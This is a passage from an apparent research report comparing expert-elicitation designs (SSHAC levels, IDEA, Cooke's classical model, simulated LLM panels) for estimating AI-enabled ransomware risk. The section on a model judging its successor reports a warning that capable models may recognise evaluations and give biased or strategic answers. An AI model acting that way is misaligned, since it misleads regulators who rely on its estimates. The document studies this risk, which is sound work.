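Using several models doesn't remove every shared error. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 come from rival companies, yet four of five panellists on each model misread the ransom question in the same way. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake common among security writers could easily reach all of them. Human experts share errors too, as when the early COVID-19 panel underestimated case counts for weeks. But that panel's organisers could compare the forecasts with reported counts each week, and there is no such check on the number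 of ransomware gangs that a new model will create.

### What the training cutoff affects

A language model has little information about events after its training data ends. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff is September 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the model. The organisers have to supply anything newer in the briefing, so the estimate depends on what they include. A human expert might notice that the briefing left out a recent attack on a hospital, but a simulated expert may have no record of it.

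The cutoff also makes simulated panels hard to test. Researchers can test human experts on a past event as long as the experts don't know the outcome, but a language model may have read the outcome during training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports, citing Li and colleagues (2026), that telling a model to forget later events doesn't make it behave like one that never learned of them.

Researchers therefore have to use events that happen after the cutoff, so checking 12-month forecasts would take a year. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, as OpenAI has already done with GPT-5.1 and Anthropic with Opus 4.1. A regulator would have to choose between an older model with a track record and a newer one that may be better but is largely untested. Short-range forecasts could be checked sooner, but they would be weaker evidence of a model's skill on questions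 about the coming year.

### When a model judges its successor

A developer could use its current model to estimate the risk from its next one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, calls this kind of problem "epistemic circularity", because the tool making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. The paper also warns that more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation and give biased or strategic answers.

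SaferAI's study came close to this situation. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to represent the best available AI, then used the same model to estimate how much damage attackers could do with AI at that level. There is no sign that this biased the results. The prompt described a hypothetical AI and the hardest task it could solve, so it gave no obvious indication that the question was about Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the simulated estimates were lower than the human ones, and a comparison with one model can't show whether that reflects general caution or something more specific.

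Organisers could reduce the risk of favouritism by hiding the new model's name, as capability-conditional questions already do. This may lower accuracy, since the panels' estimates of Cybench scores became much less accurate when Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' identities. Accuracy would probably fall less on the risk questions, because they describe the benchmark task in detail.

A safer option is to exclude the developer's own models and use several from other companies. Lorenz and Fritz took a similar risk on a smaller scale when they used a newer GPT model to classify the reasons given by GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1 and the human experts. They judged the bias from using the same model family to be small but not zero. They did not test whether a model gives lower risk estimates for its own developer's products. Researchers could easily test this by asking several models the same question with different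 developers' names and comparing the answers.

The regulator could also run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer could then neither change nor withdraw it. In the benchmark tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had Brier scores close to those of the two frontier models. The two open-weight models came out after the benchmarks, however, so their training data may have included some of the answers.

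A developer could also bias the result by trying twenty sets of personas, at about $11 a run, and reporting only the lowest estimate. Doing this with a human panel would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. The regulator could prevent selective reporting by choosing the models and prompts in advance, running the panel itself and publishing every result.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* keeps simulated experts as an option despite the circularity, because qualified humans are so scarce. It calls for more validation and for hybrid panels, in which people oversee the models' estimates. The case for hybrids is partly political, since policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as accurate as a human's.

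The tests suggest that simulated experts could produce a first set of estimates for every factor and show which factors affect the total most. Human experts could then check the wording of the questions and spend their time on the quantities for which the models' estimates differed most, such as the number of gangs. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts would have had to estimate four factors instead of ten.

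## What do faster designs lose in rigor?

The faster designs save time by shortening or dropping steps that a Level 3 SSHAC study requires. Some of those steps may improve the estimates, while others mainly help outsiders check them. A regulator with three weeks instead of two years needs to know which steps serve which purpose, and the amount of work in a study does not reliably show this.

### Two large studies that disagreed

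The SSHAC process grew out of two earthquake studies from the 1980s. According to the NRC, experts within each study gave significantly different assessments, and the studies' mean hazard estimates also differed significantly. At least one of those means must therefore have been substantially wrong, and a utility could not have worked out which to use by comparing how hard the teams had worked.

The SSHAC process was meant to make the results of different studies more consistent. That is a sensible goal, because a regulator can hardly rely on a number that depends on which team the sponsor hired. But two teams that follow the same rules can make the same mistake, so their results can be consistent but wrong.

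The NRC also claims that a higher-level study is more likely to capture the center, body and range of defensible interpretations, because it has more participants and they interact more. Kammerer and colleagues wrote three years earlier that a properly applied SSHAC process captures all three at any level, and that Level 3 adds regulatory assurance. The two statements are compatible if small teams are more likely to apply the process badly, but they could lead a sponsor to different conclusions about whether a quick study is less accurate.

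The NRC's claim rests on this reasoning about participants and interaction, and it could hardly be tested against actual earthquakes. Suppose a study gave each of 100 sites a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of very strong shaking, and regulators then watched the sites for 50 years. Over those 5,000 site-years, they should expect an average of 0.5 events. If the true chance were twice the study's estimate, they should expect an average of one. Regulators who saw no events, or one, would learn almost nothing about the study's accuracy.

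The guidelines draw instead on past projects and on interviews with 27 practitioners, two of whom also helped write them. Practitioners know where studies go wrong, so their advice deserves attention. But it is itself expert judgment, and nobody tested the practitioners on questions with known answers. The individual safeguards are easier to assess than the levels, because researchers have tested some of them on questions whose answers soon became known.

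### Shared evidence

A shared database helps keep experts from disagreeing only because they have read different things. Most quick studies replace it with a short briefing. In the cybercrime pilot, some experts had to ask how well the company was defended. An expert who pictured a bank could have given a different estimate from one who pictured a chain of garages, even if they agreed about AI.

A forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, offers some indirect evidence that shared material helps. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) describes a team that used the IDEA protocol there for four years. Its 150 participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. In the last three years, they could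 post articles and data on their group's website. Participants who added or opened more of this material scored clearly better. But diligent people probably read more and also forecast better for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't show how much the material contributed.

Shared evidence can also lead experts to anchor on the same figure, and if that figure is misleading, their errors become correlated. The Great Barrier Reef study limited the background data in its questionnaire to avoid this anchoring.

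A database doesn't have to slow a study down if staff maintain it between studies. This is easy to do with a standing panel, and a simulated panel's answers can't reflect recent developments without an up-to-date database.

### Challenge between experts

In SSHAC workshops, experts have to defend their reasons, so others can spot a misread question or a weak argument. Faster designs replace these workshops with a short discussion, as in IDEA, or an anonymous summary, as in a Delphi study.

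In the IARPA tournament, most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion moved them towards the eventual outcome. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 36 of the 44 people who revised their best estimates became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

The benefit was less clear for the group averages, which a regulator would use. When a reef group's average moved, it typically moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. Two of the reef questions were also ambiguous until the facilitator clarified them between rounds, so some of the improvement came from clarifying them, which a careful reviewer might have done before anyone answered.

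Neither study had a control group that gave a second estimate without discussion. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that simply thinking again may have caused the improvement. They add that participants who commented more had better scores, but this could also reflect diligence. An organiser could test whether discussion helps by having a random half of the experts discuss their answers while the other half revise alone.

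Discussion can also do harm. Hanea and colleagues cite research showing that groups tend towards overconfidence and groupthink, and that estimates in a Delphi study can converge without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems more likely to improve when the feedback includes the experts' reasons.

In Hanea and colleagues' study, participants gave narrower ranges after the discussion phase. Their confidence had little to do with how active they had been in the discussion, so the researchers suspect that participants became more confident simply from seeing other people's ranges, which is a weak reason for confidence.

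These results support keeping a brief exchange of reasons in a fast design. They don't show whether a week of workshops would achieve more than a video call. Workshops probably matter more when the experts need to build a model together, as seismologists do, than when they only have to estimate ten numbers.

### Trial calculations

Experts can give plausible answers to every question and still imply an overall estimate that none of them believes. In SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, a gang must complete six steps. If an expert thinks AI raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90%, the implied chance of completing all six rises from 26% (0.8⁶) to 53% (0.9⁶). The expert may not have meant to say that AI doubles the gang's chances, and would probably notice only after seeing the result.

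SSHAC experts see the results of trial calculations before they settle their models, but the feedback experts get in an IDEA study doesn't include the result of combining their estimates. The SaferAI expert who put one factor at a third of its no-AI value might have noticed the mistake if a trial calculation had shown AI making ransomware less harmful.

The argument for trial calculations comes from reasoning like this and from the experience of SSHAC practitioners. It has less quantitative support than the argument for discussion, but the safeguard takes little extra work. SaferAI's simulation already combines the answers, so organisers only have to run it earlier and let the experts respond.

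The three-week release check outlined earlier omits this step, because staff combine the answers only after the experts have finished. If staff ran the calculation on the first private answers, the experts could discuss the results in their video call on day 7. Staff should probably show percentage changes and hide the regulator's limit, because an expert who sees a total of $98 million next to a limit of $100 million may be tempted to adjust their answers.

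### Scoring experts on seed questions

Seed questions guard against experts whose ranges are too narrow or consistently too high or low. The NRC's five compulsory features don't include such a test, so even a Level 4 study can rely on experts whose calibration nobody has measured. The agency has used seed questions in other work, including 23 in a joint study with the European Union on how radioactive material spreads through the atmosphere.

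The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known scoring method, which he calls the classical model. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the respective intervals.

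The score compares those expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*. For *N* seed questions, the test statistic is

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where Σ means adding up the results for the four intervals. The sum is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so an analyst can look up how often such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's percentiles are probably wrong.

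Take an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value 40% of the time, half of them on each side.

| Where the true value falls | Expected share (*p*) | Observed share (*s*) | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

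The last column adds up to 0.311. With ten seed questions, the statistic is 2 × 10 × 0.311, or 6.22, and the calibration score is about 0.10, so the expert passes at the usual 5% threshold. With twenty questions and the same shares, the statistic doubles to 12.45 and the score falls to about 0.006. The expert is equally overconfident in both cases, but the ten-question test does not detect it.

The chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation for ten questions, and a simpler test that counts misses would catch this expert. Someone with accurate 90% ranges would miss four or more answers out of ten only 1.3% of the time. But that test would not detect milder overconfidence. If the expert missed two answers out of ten instead of four, an accurate expert would do at least that badly 26% of the time. With fifty questions, an accurate expert would still miss 20% or more of the answers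 about 2% of the time.

Few studies have that many seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, which had between 7 and 17 each. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies would fail at the 5% level. Because tests this short reliably detect only large errors, the experts' errors must often be large.

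### Do the scores improve the estimate?

Cooke weights each expert by the product of their calibration score and an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Experts below a minimum calibration score stay on the panel but get no weight. Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. In a panel of two, an expert with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 would get about 98% of the weight if the other expert's scores were 0.006 and 2.

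Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies when researchers set the weights and judged the result on the same seed questions. That test favors the weighted panels because their weights were fitted to those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted panels then won in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the later collection.

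Those wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, equal weighting did better. Cooke and colleagues report an average out-of-sample calibration score of 0.43 for performance-weighted panels and 0.54 for equally weighted ones, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weighting won because it produced narrower ranges. Its information score in the 33 studies was about twice as high, which they equate with ranges roughly half as wide.

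A narrow range helps an agency that has to allocate a budget, but an agency worried about a rare but enormous loss may prefer the wider range, because the weighted panel gives up some calibration to narrow its range. Hanea and colleagues argue that experts' certainty is valuable only when their judgments are well calibrated.

Results vary widely between studies. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* assessed whether two invasive fish species could settle in Lake Erie. The weighted panel did somewhat worse on questions that had not been used to set its weights, but it still beat an equally weighted panel. In a study of surgical procedures with eight experts and ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke found that weighting did worse than equal weights, regardless of how many seed questions they used to set the weights.

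The weights given to experts can be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time, in all 560 possible ways, and recalculated the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the weighting method in general but can't validate the weights in a particular study.

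### Critics of performance weighting

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, so independent tests matter, and Colson and Cooke describe several. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted it from the rest, and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a first analysis of 28 studies but none in a second of 40.

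Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting experts by performance. They imagine two experts and a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so they earn equal weights and the panel says 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The panel's forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the panel always gives the missing result 32% instead of 50%. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much of Clemen's result it explains.

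Hanea and colleagues report a more basic objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who doubt that organisers can measure stable differences between experts. An expert might score badly because of a distraction or an unlucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's real answers to each seed question among invented experts, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have looked much like the invented ones.

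If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Shuffling lowers the average because it mixes bad answers into the good experts' sets. The result is strong evidence that experts differ persistently, at least within one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where scoring experts would help little.

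The advantage of weighting may also be small when the experts are already good. In the IARPA tournament, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the previous year's best forecasters, which improved the forecasts slightly but not significantly. Weighting did not help significantly in the early COVID-19 surveys either.

Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the questions that matter. For example, experts on a ransomware panel could try to predict, as a seed question, how many attacks a monitoring company will count next month. Those who did well would show some knowledge of ransomware gangs and of the limits of what they know, but they might still be poor at judging how much an unreleased model will help those gangs.

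### What scoring costs, and a cheaper improvement

Hanea and Nane call Cooke's method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Twenty seed questions with three percentiles each would add 60 numbers to the 200 that SaferAI's experts gave in each round. The organisers also need someone who knows the field well to find questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Cooke and colleagues think the harder problem is finding analysts who understand the statistics and can explain them.

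A fast design can still include seed questions. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes a reliability assessment in which the Australian Department of Defence combined seed questions with IDEA. A standing panel can spread the work over many rounds and use its own short-range forecasts as seed questions once the results are known.

Organisers can get part of the benefit without any seed questions by averaging the experts' probability distributions instead of the end points of their ranges. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts considered unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability on the two ranges the experts gave.

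In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even when the experts were weighted equally.

Across 570 seed questions, averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, but they are reductions in error of about 32% and 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining distributions instead of averaging medians. The part due to performance weighting may be overstated, because they seem to have measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

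Averaging the end points can produce ranges that are too narrow, but it doesn't always. The reef groups averaged theirs, and their 80% ranges still contained the truth 77% of the time. In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, however, the averaged ranges failed the calibration test at the 5% level. SaferAI's simulation avoids the problem because each run draws from a single expert's distributions.

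### Continuous review and documentation

Continuous review is meant to catch omissions, biased judgments and plain mistakes early. Kammerer and colleagues wanted it even for the small Level 1 or 2 studies that check whether an older study is out of date. They reasoned that it increases confidence in the outcome, which is a claim about assurance more than accuracy.

In SaferAI's test, one reviewer spotted every falsified probability. This is a small piece of evidence that review catches errors, but he reviewed finished numbers, so the test doesn't show that continuous review is better than review at the end.

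The main reason to review questions early is to save time. SaferAI's ransom question could be read in two ways, and a reviewer who noticed this before anyone answered could have fixed it in minutes. In the three-week release check, the two reviewers first comment on days 10 to 12, when fixing such a question would mean returning to day 5. Having them read the questions on day 4 instead would add little to the schedule.

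Full documentation lets others find mistakes later, though it doesn't make the first estimate more accurate. For example, Cooke and his colleagues published the data from their studies, so Clemen and others could test the method. Colson and Cooke could then point out large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and earlier published ones. After the largest test of the method was published, they also checked its computer code against the standard software, found errors, and corrected them.

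Documentation saves time in a design that relies on updates. A panel can decide whether its original reasons still hold only if it wrote them down. When a new model comes out, good notes let staff reopen one estimate without redoing the rest. Kammerer and colleagues found, however, that the quality of documentation varies widely across the Department of Energy's existing seismic studies.

Simulated panels produce complete transcripts at no extra cost, but someone has to read them. A regulator who received only the Opus 4.1 panel's written reasons would not have seen that the panel had misread the ransom question.

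### What each design keeps

The table shows which safeguards each design includes under its usual rules. "Optional" means organisers can add the safeguard without changing the basic design. The release check is the three-week schedule without the changes suggested above.

| Design | Shared evidence | Challenge between experts | Trial calculations | Seed questions | Continuous review | Documentation |
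|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 SSHAC study | Full database | Workshops | Yes | Not required | Yes | Full |
| Cooke's classical model | Briefing | Optional | Optional | Yes | Optional | Answers and scores |
| One-off IDEA study | Briefing and shared sources | One discussion | Optional | Optional | Optional | Estimates and reasons |
| Reused capability-conditional estimate | Fixed at the evidence cutoff | Only in the original study | Only in the original study | Only if the original study had them | Only in the original study | From the original study, plus the new test score |
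| Standing panel | Updated each round | Optional | Optional | Yes, if it scores past forecasts | Optional | Usually a short report |
| Three-week release check | Changes since the base study | One video call | No | No | No, two reviewers at the end | Changes since the base study |
| Simulated panel | Only what the briefing contains | Summaries by a mediator | Optional | Optional, if the answers are not in the training data | Optional | Complete transcripts |
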